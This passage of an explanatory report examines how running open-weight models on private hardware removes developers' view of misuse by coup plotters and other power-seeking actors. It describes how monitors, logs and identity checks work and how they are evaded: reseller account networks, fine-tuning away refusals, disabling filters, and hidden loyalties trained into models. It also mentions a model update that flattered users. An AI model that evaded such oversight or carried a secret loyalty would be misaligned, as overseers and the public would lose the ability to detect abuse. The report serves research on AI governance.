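# Open-weight AI on private hardware and the loss of developers' view of who uses it for what

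## What does it mean to run an AI model on your own hardware?

Anyone can download and run an open-weight AI model. Most chatbot users send their questions to a company's servers, and the company can keep a record of them. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own machine sends the model's developer nothing, so the developer doesn't learn how they use it. This usually concerns only the user, but it matters politically when the user is planning a coup, faking public support before an election or compiling lists of dissidents, because the developer's records might have given somebody a warning. It is still unclear how much warning such records could give and what other evidence might replace them.

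### Weights and inference

An AI model of this kind consists mostly of numbers called weights. During training, the developer's software processes a very large amount of text and adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well. Amazon's Ergo model, released on 1 December 2026, has 1.1 trillion weights and uses 55 billion of them to process each token (a word or a piece of a word), according to Anews's *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (2026).

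Inference means running the finished model. Software splits the user's text into tokens, converts them into numbers and uses the model's weights to perform a long series of calculations on those numbers. The result is a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

Running a model does not require the developer's involvement. The weights are a file, and a computer with enough memory can do the arithmetic without an internet connection. Memory is a limit for the largest models. At one byte per weight, Ergo would fill 1.1 terabytes, while a model with a billion weights needs about one gigabyte and fits on a phone.

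Anyone who has the model file can also change it. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, can teach a model the vocabulary of a profession or remove its trained tendency to refuse certain requests.

### Open weights and open source

People often call downloadable models "open source", which is usually inaccurate. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, most developers publish the weights but not the training code or training data. Some also attach licence conditions that open-source software would not carry; Meta's Llama models are the standard example. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open source most people in the field use, cautions in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* that a publicly available project is not necessarily open in any meaningful sense. Mozilla's *The State of Open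 Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases against that definition and found that none included the data recipe it requires. Some models are fully open. A public consortium in Switzerland, for example, trained one on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code.

The distinction matters to researchers who want to reproduce a model, but it hardly matters for who can see the model's use, since the weights are enough to run it. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor and colleagues likewise counted a model as open if its weights were widely available, whatever else the developer withheld and whatever restrictions the licence imposed.

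Licences restrict how models may be used. Amazon lets anyone modify Ergo and build it into commercial products, subject to the company's acceptable use policy. But Amazon can enforce that policy only if it finds out about a breach, and it receives no record of what Ergo does on somebody else's machine.

In late 2026, many open-weight models are available, and Chinese companies make a large share of them. Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models, Z.ai the GLM models, Alibaba the Qwen models, and DeepSeek the models that carry its name. *Introducing Amazon Ergo* (2026) compares Amazon's new model with open-weight rivals including Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM 5.3, Mistral Large 4 from the French company Mistral, and Muse Spark Open from Meta. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model released in August, received almost 19,000 "likes" in under three months on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models,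 according to *Hugging Face报告* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The same report puts the leading open models two to five months behind the best closed ones on some benchmarks.

### One request, three arrangements

Suppose a campaign worker asks an AI model to translate a leaflet into three languages. The text of the request is the same wherever the model runs, but the organisations that handle it vary.

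In the first arrangement, the worker uses the developer's hosted service, either through an app or through a programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests. The leaflet travels over the internet to servers that the developer owns or rents, the model translates it there, and the translation travels back. The developer can store both texts, along with the account, the time and the payment details. If the worker used an app that another firm built on the developer's API, that firm also handles the request and can keep a copy. The worker's internet provider can see that the worker connected to the service, though encryption normally hides the text. Because every request passes through the developer's servers, the developer can check who its customers are and monitor for misuse. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues,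 2026) treats this as a basic difference between closed and open-weight models.

In the second arrangement, the worker uses an open-weight model hosted by a third party. Amazon's cloud service Bedrock, for instance, offers DeepSeek V3.2, Alibaba's Qwen3 Coder Next and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Amazon could record a request to DeepSeek V3.2 on Bedrock, but DeepSeek, which trained the model, need not receive anything. Some requests also pass through an intermediary such as OpenRouter, an American company that forwards customers' requests to the model they choose and so has its own billing records. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites a congressional report that in August 2026, 60 percent of the American token requests in OpenRouter's data went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. A great deal of open-weight use therefore leaves records with a company other than the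 model's developer.

The third arrangement is local deployment. In *The state of open source AI models in 2025*, Clyburn (2026) describes the usual steps, which are to download a model from a public registry such as Hugging Face and then run it with a program such as Ollama. After that, the leaflet never leaves the machine. Only the campaign handles the request, and whether a record exists depends on how the campaign has set up its computers. A large organisation that runs a model on an internal server for its staff may well log every request for security or billing, but it keeps those logs itself.

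| Arrangement | Who handles the request | Who could record its text | What the model's developer receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's hosted service | The developer, and any firm whose app passes the request on | The same organisations | The full request, with account details |
| Open-weight model on a third party's servers | The host, and any routing service in between | The same organisations | Nothing, unless the host shares it |
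| Local deployment | The user, or the user's own organisation | The user, or the user's own organisation | Nothing |

Real cases can be messier than the table. Downloading a model may leave an entry in the registry's logs, but that entry shows at most who fetched the file, and a copy that arrives on a USB stick leaves no entry there. A local model that can search the web contacts outside sites. Some users run open weights on a machine they rent from a cloud company, which falls between the second and third arrangements. The cloud company knows who the customer is and which machine they rent, while the customer controls the software and decides whether to keep the prompts.

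Ergo is available in all of these forms. Amazon sees a customer's requests when they use Ergo on Bedrock, but not when they run the same file in a private server room. Usage visibility, meaning a developer's ability to see who uses its model and for what, therefore depends on where the model runs, and the open release matters because it lets the user choose where that is.

### Why a release cannot be recalled

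A developer that finds a fault in its hosted model can change the model for everybody at once. In 2025, OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that an April update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues compare this episode with OpenAI's release of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. OpenAI could not have reversed that release, because the downloaded copies were not on its servers.

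Sites such as Hugging Face can delete a model, which according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a significant barrier to casual malicious users. Someone determined can still find a copy that another person has stored or uploaded elsewhere. The developer can publish a repaired version but cannot make anyone install it. Other people can fine-tune the original, compress it to run on cheaper machines, build it into other software and pass the result on. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that they can do so without the developer's cooperation or knowledge. 凤凰网 reported that developers have built more than 170,000 derivative models on Alibaba's Qwen alone.

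Companies that publish open weights also accept this point. Z.ai, the maker of the GLM models, wrote a risk framework with the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls open-weight releases "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. It also lists the loss of visibility first among the misuse risks. Z.ai has a commercial interest in open release, so its admission carries more weight than the same words from a competitor that sells only hosted access. Its release of GLM-5.3 followed the same logic. Selected security partners tested the model under controlled conditions, and Z.ai then widened access through an API. It published the weights last, after completing its safety evaluations, so it could still have changed its plans during the earlier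 stages.

If every developer stopped publishing weights tomorrow, the copies already on private drives would keep working, and developers still couldn't see how they were used. How those copies compare with newer models would change over time. Withdrawing a model can affect people who use it through a third-party host, because the host can stop offering it, and for the very largest models that may be most users. But withdrawal doesn't stop an organisation that has the file and the machines to run it.

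### Who runs models locally

Most local use appears to be lawful and ordinary. Clyburn names hobbyists and organisations that need to keep their AI on their own premises or under national control as typical users. A hospital, for example, may not be allowed to send patient records to an outside company, and a research station may have no reliable internet connection. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on their phone without a signal.

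Companies also choose open weights because they are cheap and because they can adapt them. The congressional report that Uren discusses looked at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor. All three said they picked models on performance, cost, speed and flexibility. Anysphere used Kimi K2.5 as the base for its own coding model. (These firms use open-weight models; that does not mean they run every one of them on their own machines.)

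Nobody has counted local use directly, and the lack of records that makes it private also makes it hard to count. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, an article on Mozilla.ai's blog, criticizes studies based on OpenRouter's data for missing the small models that people run on ordinary computers. Download figures provide some of the missing information. Among Hugging Face models with a declared size, those with fewer than a billion weights account for 83 percent of all downloads to date and those with more than 100 billion for about one percent, according to theCUBE Research. Downloads are a crude measure, because automated systems fetch the same file repeatedly, and they do not show what anyone did with it. Still, these figures do not suggest that most local users have something to hide, and an investigator who treated local deployment as suspicious in itself would mostly find clinics,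 programmers and farmers.

### Seeking power, from inside the state and from outside

Power-seeking actors, the users of interest here, are a small minority. A power-seeking actor is a person or group that tries to gain or keep political power by illegitimate means, such as a governor who falsifies the vote count to stay in office.

A coup is an illegal seizure of power from the people who govern, usually by soldiers or others within the state. Chile's armed forces carried one out in September 1973, overthrowing President Salvador Allende. In a self-coup, a leader already in office illegally takes more power. Alberto Fujimori, the elected president of Peru, did this in April 1992 when he dissolved Congress and suspended the constitution with the army's support.

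An influence operation is a coordinated, deceptive attempt to shape public opinion or politics. For example, before the 2016 American presidential election, employees of the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, posed as Americans on social media. Repression means that those in power use force, detention, surveillance or threats to stop people from opposing them. The mass arrests of protesters in Belarus after the August 2020 presidential election are a clear example.

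Existing work on the misuse of open-weight models does not sort actors along these political lines. Tse and colleagues rank actors by skill and means, from ordinary users through skilled developers and professional teams to well-resourced actors. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, profiles actors by six attributes. These include technical sophistication, money and time horizon, but not control of a state. That is reasonable for Zhang's purpose, since he deals with cyberattacks and attacks using chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where the main issue is whether someone can carry out such an attack at all.

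For coups and repression, whether the actor already controls the state matters at least as much. A developer that notices something alarming in its records can report an opposition militia to the police, who have every reason to act. But if the user is the president's office, the police may answer to the president. A government can also order companies on its territory to hand over records or keep quiet about them, and it can usually pay for its own machines. An actor out of power has to hide from the authorities, whereas one in power may need to hide only from courts, journalists, foreign governments and any of its own officials who would object.

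The line does not exactly separate civilians from state employees. Officers who plot against their government may have access to its computers, but they do not control the state, and discovery by their superiors would ruin them. Control also depends on the country. A foreign government that meddles in an election controls its own police and data centres but not those of the country holding the election, so investigators there are free to pursue it, although it may be hard to reach.

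## What do developers see of their users, and what is left when a model runs locally?

Investigators can get a suspect's records from an AI company only if the company has kept them. Those records depend on the company's identity checks, logging, abuse monitoring and audit trails. When a model runs locally, these controls exist only if the user sets them up.

### Identity checks

A know-your-customer check (KYC) connects an account with a real person or organisation. Ordinary accounts start with weak evidence, such as an email address, a phone number or a payment card. Providers ask for documents when they want stronger evidence. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires individuals to show a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and they may have to take a live selfie. Someone who signs up for an organisation also gives its legal name, address and business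 registration number. A contractor, Persona, collects and holds the images. Anthropic can view them on Persona's systems, for example when a user appeals, but doesn't copy them to its own.

Anthropic runs this check only in some situations, such as when a user wants certain capabilities, so a Claude account may not be linked to a verified name. In 2025, OpenAI introduced a similar requirement for organisations that wanted to use some of its more advanced models through the API.

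Anthropic also chooses its customers for its most capable models. It uses the term "covered models" for those it thinks create elevated risk if misused. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six as of November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available, but only approved partners can use Claude Mythos 5.2.

Providers also restrict access by country. Anthropic offers no commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, according to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). A provider can enforce such a limit partly by checking where a connection comes from, but users can sometimes get around this check with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through another country.

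A company can verify who a customer is without learning what they want. If a governor plans to stay in office illegally, an aide can pass every identity check with a genuine passport. The check becomes useful once something else draws attention to the account, because the company can then give the police a name and has a better chance of recognising the same person on a second account.

When a model runs locally, no outside party has to check who uses it or for what. An organisation that runs a model on an internal server may require staff to log in, which links requests to named employees, but the organisation issues those logins and can delete them. The model's licence does little to make up for this. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese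 military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

### Logs and how long companies keep them

A provider's log entry can hold the prompt (the user's text), the answer, the account and the time. It may also include the IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) and other metadata, such as which software sent the request. Companies use logs to find faults, charge customers and investigate misuse.

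An investigator needs to know how long a developer keeps the text of conversations. When someone on a consumer plan deletes a chat with Claude, Anthropic removes it from its back-end systems within 30 days, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. Anthropic requires at least 30 days of retention for businesses that use covered models. OpenAI described its own retention limits in 2025, during a copyright case brought against it by the New York Times. The court had ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, so a legal order can override a company's normal deletion schedule.

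| Service | Ordinary retention | What can extend it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude consumer plans | While the user keeps the chat, then up to 30 days after deletion | A misuse flag, permission to use the chat for training, or a legal duty |
| Anthropic's covered models, business use | At least 30 days, then automatic deletion | A safety investigation or a legal duty |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | As the customer's administrators decide, then up to 30 days after deletion | A legal duty |
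| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days in OpenAI's logs | A legal duty |

Google's retention periods were longer in 2025. Under its Gemini API terms, it kept prompts and outputs for 55 days to detect abuse. It kept chats from its consumer app for up to three years if human reviewers had seen them.

Suppose an official spends six months using an API to prepare an illegal extension of his term, and the provider deletes logs after thirty days. An investigator who obtains the logs on the last day will find about five months of requests gone, except for any that the provider's software flagged. Anthropic keeps flagged text for up to two years and its classifiers' scores for that text for up to seven, including for commercial customers. Four years after the event, an investigator might learn that software had rated a chat as a violation but be unable to read the chat.

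A local deployment can also keep logs, such as an organisation's server records or a chat program's saved history. But whoever runs the machine decides whether to turn logging on, and can edit or delete the files afterwards. No outside company is likely to have a second copy to check them against.

Police who seize the computer may still find the model file, saved chats or documents that the model helped write. But they must first know that the machine exists and have the power to seize it, and the user may have encrypted or wiped the drive. A provider's log is easier to obtain partly because the suspect cannot wipe it.

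### Abuse monitoring

Abuse monitoring usually begins with classifiers, models that score how likely text is to break a rule. The provider can run a classifier on the prompt, the answer or both, and can block a response in real time. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, add that companies can monitor the hardware and the model's internal calculations. They describe substantial limits to all these methods and recommend combining safeguards so that one can catch what another misses.

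According to the German broadcaster DW, OpenAI scans content automatically in real time and can restrict or ban accounts that break its rules. The software passes serious cases to human reviewers, and the company may share account details with the police if the reviewers find a credible threat.

A single request rarely gives a developer enough to act on. A campaign worker who wants a leaflet in three languages sends much the same text as someone preparing leaflets for a fake grassroots movement. Anthropic gives the example of an ordinary-looking prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give insights based on real data. The company became suspicious because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Those accounts were collecting answers to train a competing model, a practice called distillation.

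Some attempts to defeat a model's safeguards can also be detected only by comparing many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes users who send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work. A classifier that examines each request separately may miss the one that succeeds, but software that compares them all can identify what the user is trying to do. Anthropic gives this as its reason for keeping business customers' data for 30 days.

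Companies can also look for patterns without staff reading the conversations. Anthropic's Clio, presented in December 2024, uses a model to summarise each conversation, groups similar summaries and describes the groups without personal details. Analysts see the groups first. Anthropic said Clio helped it find a network of automated accounts producing spam to manipulate search results, although no individual conversation had broken its rules. A system like this shows that many accounts are doing the same thing, but finding out who is behind them takes further investigation.

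#### How investigators link accounts

An investigation often starts with one account, perhaps one that a classifier flagged or another company reported. The investigator then looks for other accounts that share something with it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an inquiry into articles about African politics that began with a lead from Meta.

Shared payment cards and similar timing can help a developer link accounts. Anthropic found that accounts it attributed to DeepSeek sent synchronised traffic, shared payment methods and followed identical patterns, as if someone were spreading a workload across them. It also compared IP addresses and request metadata, and says it used the metadata to identify particular researchers at the company.

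Language can contradict what users say about themselves. OpenAI investigated accounts that drafted emails in the name of a Hong Kong consultancy. The users wrote in Simplified Chinese characters, which are standard in mainland China, rather than the Traditional characters common in Hong Kong. They also worked mainly during mainland business hours and connected through VPNs. OpenAI concluded that they were probably in mainland China. Other users have disclosed their work directly, including a few people at scam centres in Cambodia who gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice.

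Finally, the investigator can compare a model's output with what appears in public. OpenAI matched text from ChatGPT accounts with social media comments and news articles, including one article that a user had edited the day before it appeared under another person's name. Such a match is stronger evidence than a shared language, because very few unrelated people would have produced the same text just before it appeared.

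Investigators need several clues to identify an operation's accounts, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to an operation, and a clue appears in 90 percent of the operation's accounts and 5 percent of all others. By Bayes' rule, the clue multiplies the odds that an account belongs to the operation by 0.90/0.05, or 18. One clue therefore raises the odds from about 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 5,600, so nearly every account that shows it does not belong to the operation. Three independent clues of the same strength give a probability of about 5.5 percent, four give 51 percent and five give 95 percent.

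The calculation works only if the clues are independent, and often they are not. Someone who writes in Simplified Chinese is more likely to keep Chinese business hours, so the second clue adds less evidence than it would on its own. Customers of the same reseller may share a payment method without knowing each other. An investigator who treats such clues as independent will link unrelated people to the operation.

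#### From a ban to a police referral

Once a provider is confident enough, it can ban the accounts. A ban takes away the user's access for a while and shows them that someone has noticed, but it doesn't warn anyone outside the company. The provider can do that separately, as Anthropic did when it shared technical indicators from the distillation campaigns with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities.

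Whether to inform the police is a separate decision. In June 2025, for example, OpenAI's automated system flagged an account, and reviewers considered whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI told Canada's government in a letter that it had closed the account but had not seen the credible and imminent planning that its rules required for a referral. The following February, police alleged that the account's owner had killed eight people in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported.

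The suspect had also opened a second account. Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats* reports that OpenAI later promised to tell the police about threats even when a user names no target or time. The Canadian news site The Logic quoted the company as saying that it would refer the suspect's first account to the police under its revised rules. OpenAI had the relevant information eight months before the attack but did not pass it on because it fell short of the company's threshold at the time.

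Lower reporting thresholds bring more reports about people who would never have harmed anyone. Political cases would add another difficulty, because a request about emergency powers can come from a law student as easily as from a plotter. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), an article in a University of Minnesota law journal, proposes a legal duty to report clear threats and an independent group of experts for borderline cases. It concedes that the duty alone might not have settled a case like Tumbler Ridge. The expert group is meant to relieve some of the pressure on providers, but a provider would still have to notice the material first.

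#### Monitoring on a private machine

A local user can install the same kinds of filters that a provider uses. Companies do this to stop staff or customers from misusing an internal tool. But Casper and colleagues note that anyone with access to the model can easily disable filters that run outside it. Users can also remove the refusals that a developer trained into the weights.

Only the user finds out when a local model refuses a request. The provider of a hosted model can record the refusal, count further attempts and look at what else the account has done. On a private machine, the user can rephrase the request hundreds of times without anyone counting. Nobody can compare those attempts with other users' requests either, since each machine holds only its own owner's requests.

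### Audit trails

An audit trail is a stored record that lets someone later reconstruct who did what and when. On a hosted service, it draws on all the controls above and might link a verified name and payment card to a series of requests, the classifier scores and the reviewer's decision to close the account.

Police generally need legal authority to obtain such records. OpenAI's published policy for American law enforcement has required a search warrant for the content of conversations, while a subpoena could be enough for basic account details. Anthropic says it discloses identity-verification data when valid legal process requires it. If the company deleted the text after 30 days, police who serve a warrant on day 40 may get a name and billing history but no conversation.

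A court also needs to trust that nobody changed the record. Anthropic's rules for retained business data on covered models partly address this. By default, its staff cannot read the conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in controlled circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and every access goes into a log that the reviewers cannot suppress or alter. Anthropic presents this as a protection for its customers' privacy, but it could also help establish later which employees had handled the evidence.

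A common way to make changes to a log detectable is to give each entry a hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from the entry's text. Even a small change to the text produces a different hash. Each calculation also includes the previous entry's hash, so altering entry 50 makes every later hash wrong.

A hash-chained log doesn't solve the problem for a local deployment, because the machine's owner can alter an entry and recalculate every hash from that point on. The false log is then internally consistent, and an outsider can detect the change only if they already hold one of the hashes that were replaced. A hospital might deposit hashes with an auditor every night so that it can later prove what it did, but a group planning to seize power has no such incentive. Because owners can rewrite their logs, an innocent local user may also struggle to prove that their own log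 is complete.

A provider's records have limits too, since they cover only the use of the model and not what happened next. OpenAI could see the emails that users drafted for the supposed Hong Kong consultancy but couldn't tell whether anyone sent them. In a romance scam, its main evidence for the number of victims was what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, which it couldn't independently verify. Similarly, a record that someone drafted a decree would not show whether anybody intended to issue it.

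| Control | Why it depends on hosting | What remains in a local deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | The provider can refuse access until customers show who they are | Staff logins, if the organisation requires them |
| Logging | Requests and answers pass through the provider's servers | Logs the user chooses to keep, and traces on a machine that police manage to seize |
| Abuse monitoring | The provider can compare many requests and accounts, and act on the result | Filters that the user can switch off, with no view of other users |
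| Audit trail | Someone other than the user holds the record | A record in the user's hands, which outsiders can check only with evidence from elsewhere |

### How Concordia AI and Z.ai describe the loss

The framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026 gives a similar list from the developer's side. Tse and colleagues write that after an open release, developers cannot monitor deployments, detect patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse to its source. This makes harm harder to prevent and to repair. Developers also don't learn when somebody has removed a model's safeguards.

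Their framework accompanies a more general one, the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, which Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Lab. The general framework sorts models into three zones. Developers can release green models with standard precautions, yellow models are acceptable only with extra safeguards, and red models require extraordinary restrictions. For yellow models, the general framework relies on KYC, restrictions on API inputs and outputs, and oversight of where and how people deploy the model. Tse and colleagues point out that all of these measures require the developer to control the connection between user and model. With open weights, the developer doesn't control that connection, so all of the measures fail.

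They respond by moving the safeguards earlier. Since a developer cannot correct a mistake after release, it should treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one, and judge the model by the worst that a skilled team could make of it. According to Özcan and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly acknowledges that misuse is difficult to monitor after release and encourages open-weight developers to concentrate on safeguards and documentation beforehand.

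Tse and colleagues suggest that developers look for indirect signals after release by studying abuse of comparable hosted models, examining modified versions that people share publicly and exchanging warnings with other companies. This may reveal that a certain kind of misuse is spreading, but it would not identify who is doing it on a particular private server. Tse and colleagues accept that these techniques "do not close the visibility gap".

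Their account only partly fits political misuse. The serious risks it adopts from the general framework are cyberattacks, biological threats, loss of control over AI, and large-scale persuasion or manipulation, the last of which covers many influence operations. Coups and repression are not on the list, so a model could pass every test in the framework without anyone asking how a security ministry might use it. The same three controls would be missing in that case, but the proposed remedy of stricter testing before release would help less. A ministry that sorts citizens' letters by political opinion needs only ordinary language skills, which no developer will withhold from a general-purpose model.

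### Where hosted visibility stops

Tse and colleagues also warn against overstating the contrast between hosted and local models, because even developers that host their models have only a limited view of how people use them. Several of the gaps come from the developers' own contracts.

#### Zero-retention contracts

Some business customers refuse to let an AI company store their data, which may include medical records or trade secrets. OpenAI offers approved API customers two options. Modified Abuse Monitoring leaves almost all customer content out of the abuse logs, and Zero Data Retention is for customers that want OpenAI to store none of it. Customers who choose either option become responsible for making sure their own users follow OpenAI's rules. US law still requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so OpenAI keeps images flagged for it even under Zero Data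 Retention.

A provider with such a contract can still run a classifier on a request as it arrives, but it cannot read the conversation a month later and has trouble seeing patterns that develop over weeks. Anthropic gave these limits as its reason for ending zero retention on covered models in June 2026. The change also applied to customers who reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, although on Amazon Bedrock and Google's platform the retained data stays in the cloud provider's environment.

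OpenAI is instead developing a system called Private Safety Processing to find misuse across related requests without keeping the data, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI would receive only a narrow safety signal. If the system works as OpenAI describes, the company could learn that something was wrong with an account and act on it. But police would learn much less from the signal than from the conversations, and a customer who disputed the signal would have less to check it against.

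Anthropic has since made some concessions to its customers. It is introducing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will let organisations keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. Until then, eligible customers can use the Fable models for internal business purposes with zero data retention, though real-time classifiers still run and Anthropic can withdraw the option if it sees misuse. But if the organisation itself is the suspect, storage it controls raises some of the same doubts as a log on a private server.

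#### False identities and resellers

Identity checks work badly against people who prepare for them. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Much of the access came through commercial resellers, which open accounts in bulk and sell access to customers the provider does not serve. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. It mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them.

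Anthropic nevertheless says it identified the companies with high confidence, in some cases with confirmation from industry partners. This claim deserves some caution because Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and used the case to argue for export controls. By its own account, detection depended on a large volume of requests. Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, but that campaign produced over 13 million exchanges in total. A small group that needs a few hundred answers through a reseller would leave a much fainter pattern, and a provider that missed the group would have no case to publish. The published cases therefore cannot show what share of such users providers catch.

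Ordinary business arrangements can have a similar effect without any fraud. When a firm builds an app on an API, the model's developer has an account for the firm, but only the firm has accounts for the app's users. The developer may see every prompt and still not know who wrote it. An investigator has to get that information from the firm.

#### Closed models on government systems

Closed models sometimes run where their developers cannot monitor them. Governments with secret material want AI on their own networks, some of which are air-gapped, or disconnected from outside networks. In 2024 Microsoft said it had installed OpenAI's GPT-4 on an isolated cloud for American intelligence agencies. Google sells a version of its cloud that can run Gemini models without an internet connection. In early 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National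 Laboratory, which works on nuclear weapons.

The weights in these cases remain secret from the public, but the developer's view of usage is limited much as it is when a model runs locally. Prompts on an air-gapped network cannot reach the developer, which gets usage records only if the customer exports them or allows the developer's staff onto the system. An intelligence agency has good reason to keep its prompts from a private company, since its questions could reveal its sources.

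When a developer supplies a model directly to a government instead of offering it for public download, it knows who the customer is, has negotiated the terms of use and can refuse to provide the next version. It may also have trained the model to refuse certain tasks, and the customer may not have permission to change it. But none of this lets the developer see what officials type into the model.

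A government agency may keep thorough logs of its own, both for security and because the law often requires it to preserve records. Those logs could be excellent evidence of a self-coup or illegal surveillance, but outsiders can read them only if a court, a legislature or an internal inspector has the authority to demand them and the agency complies.

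## Would usage records give warning of a coup?

Anyone who plans a coup has to draft decrees, decide whom to arrest and find out which units will obey. A plotter who used a hosted chatbot for this work would leave text on a company's servers. That text might still not give anyone warning in time, because plotters' requests resemble many lawful ones and the official who receives a warning may be part of the plot.

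### What AI could do for plotters

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe three ways a small group could use AI to take over a state. Their report for the research organisation Forethought, *AI-Enabled Coups*, is about systems that outperform the best human experts in fields such as hacking, weapons design and political strategy. In their view, the AI of April 2025 was too limited to help much with a coup. Models have improved a lot since then, but people still do most of the work in armies and ministries.

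One way to carry out a coup is to replace soldiers or officials with AI systems that are loyal to a single leader. In one of the report's scenarios, a popular president puts AI throughout the executive branch and demands that it prioritize presidential orders, with only minimal checks on legality. A provider that hosted these systems would mostly see the work that officials used to do, such as drafting orders or choosing which companies to inspect. It might also hold the model's standing instructions and fine-tuning examples, which would reveal more, since ordinary office automation doesn't require a model to put the president above the law. But a government with such plans would have good reason to run the model on its own network.

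Another way is to build a secret loyalty into a model, so that it appears to serve its owner while working for somebody else. Davidson and colleagues think the most likely culprit is an executive at a leading AI company, who could use the company's own AI systems to build in the loyalty and pass it on to each new generation until an army deploys one of them. The evidence would be in the company's internal records, such as training data, code changes and the tasks staff gave to AI research assistants, and not in customers' requests. Davidson and colleagues therefore want companies to log and review internal use, though they note that companies may hesitate because a court could later demand the logs.

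With open weights, someone outside the company that developed a model could also try to train a hidden loyalty into it. A defence contractor, for example, could download the model, do this without the developer seeing, and sell the result to an army.

The last way AI could enable a coup is through exclusive access, where a few people control far stronger AI than anyone else. They might use it to look for flaws in military communications, find loopholes in a constitution or work out which commanders would go along with them. A provider's log of these requests could reveal a lot about their plans. But these people would be company executives and senior officials, and Davidson and colleagues expect that some could demand unmonitored access.

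Open release works against this last danger because nobody has exclusive access to a file that anyone can download. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing AI's strategic abilities widely, except for military and hacking abilities, so that no group gains an overwhelming lead. Although developers can't see what a plotter asks an openly released model running on private hardware, the plotter's opponents can use the same model.

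Even with full logs, a reviewer might not recognise a plot. Davidson and colleagues note that some preparation for a coup looks much like lobbying, and that people who repair computer systems begin by looking for flaws, as attackers do. They recommend reviewing use over many sessions and taking account of each user's role. A logistics officer could routinely ask for the names of battalion commanders near the capital, but the same request would be alarming if it came from a governor who had just lost an election.

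### Would AI leave fewer people to talk?

Coup plotters have always needed other people, who can refuse to help or reveal the plot. In 1973, President Nixon's attorney general and his deputy resigned because they would not dismiss the special prosecutor investigating Watergate. Davidson and colleagues cite this episode, along with soldiers who refused to join coups, as evidence that human reluctance limits what leaders can do. If AI systems did the work, fewer people could refuse an order or warn a journalist, and investigators would have fewer witnesses to question afterwards. Records of what the plotters asked the AI systems to do would then be more valuable as evidence.

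The argument needs some qualification because some coups have needed very few people. Davidson and colleagues mention the 60 troops who deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and the ten soldiers who carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Small groups can succeed if the rest of the army does nothing. The people who can stop a coup therefore include many who never join the plot, and AI removes their resistance as an obstacle only if it has replaced much of the army or can mislead it. In one of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, plotters hack an AI system that advises officers and use it to persuade them all that the coup already has broad support.

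A more serious difficulty is that the leaders best placed to replace people with AI can also choose where the AI runs and who may read its logs, so outsiders would be least likely to get the records when they mattered most. Still, using AI produces text, whereas a spoken conversation usually leaves no record.

South Korea's failed self-coup of 2024 is a partial test of whether usage records would give warning, because many people took part and one of the president's bodyguards allegedly consulted a chatbot.

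### The bodyguard who asked ChatGPT about martial law

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television late on 3 December 2024. Soldiers and police blockaded the National Assembly, but lawmakers broke through and voted to repeal the measure within hours, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article "South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon" (2026). The Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April.

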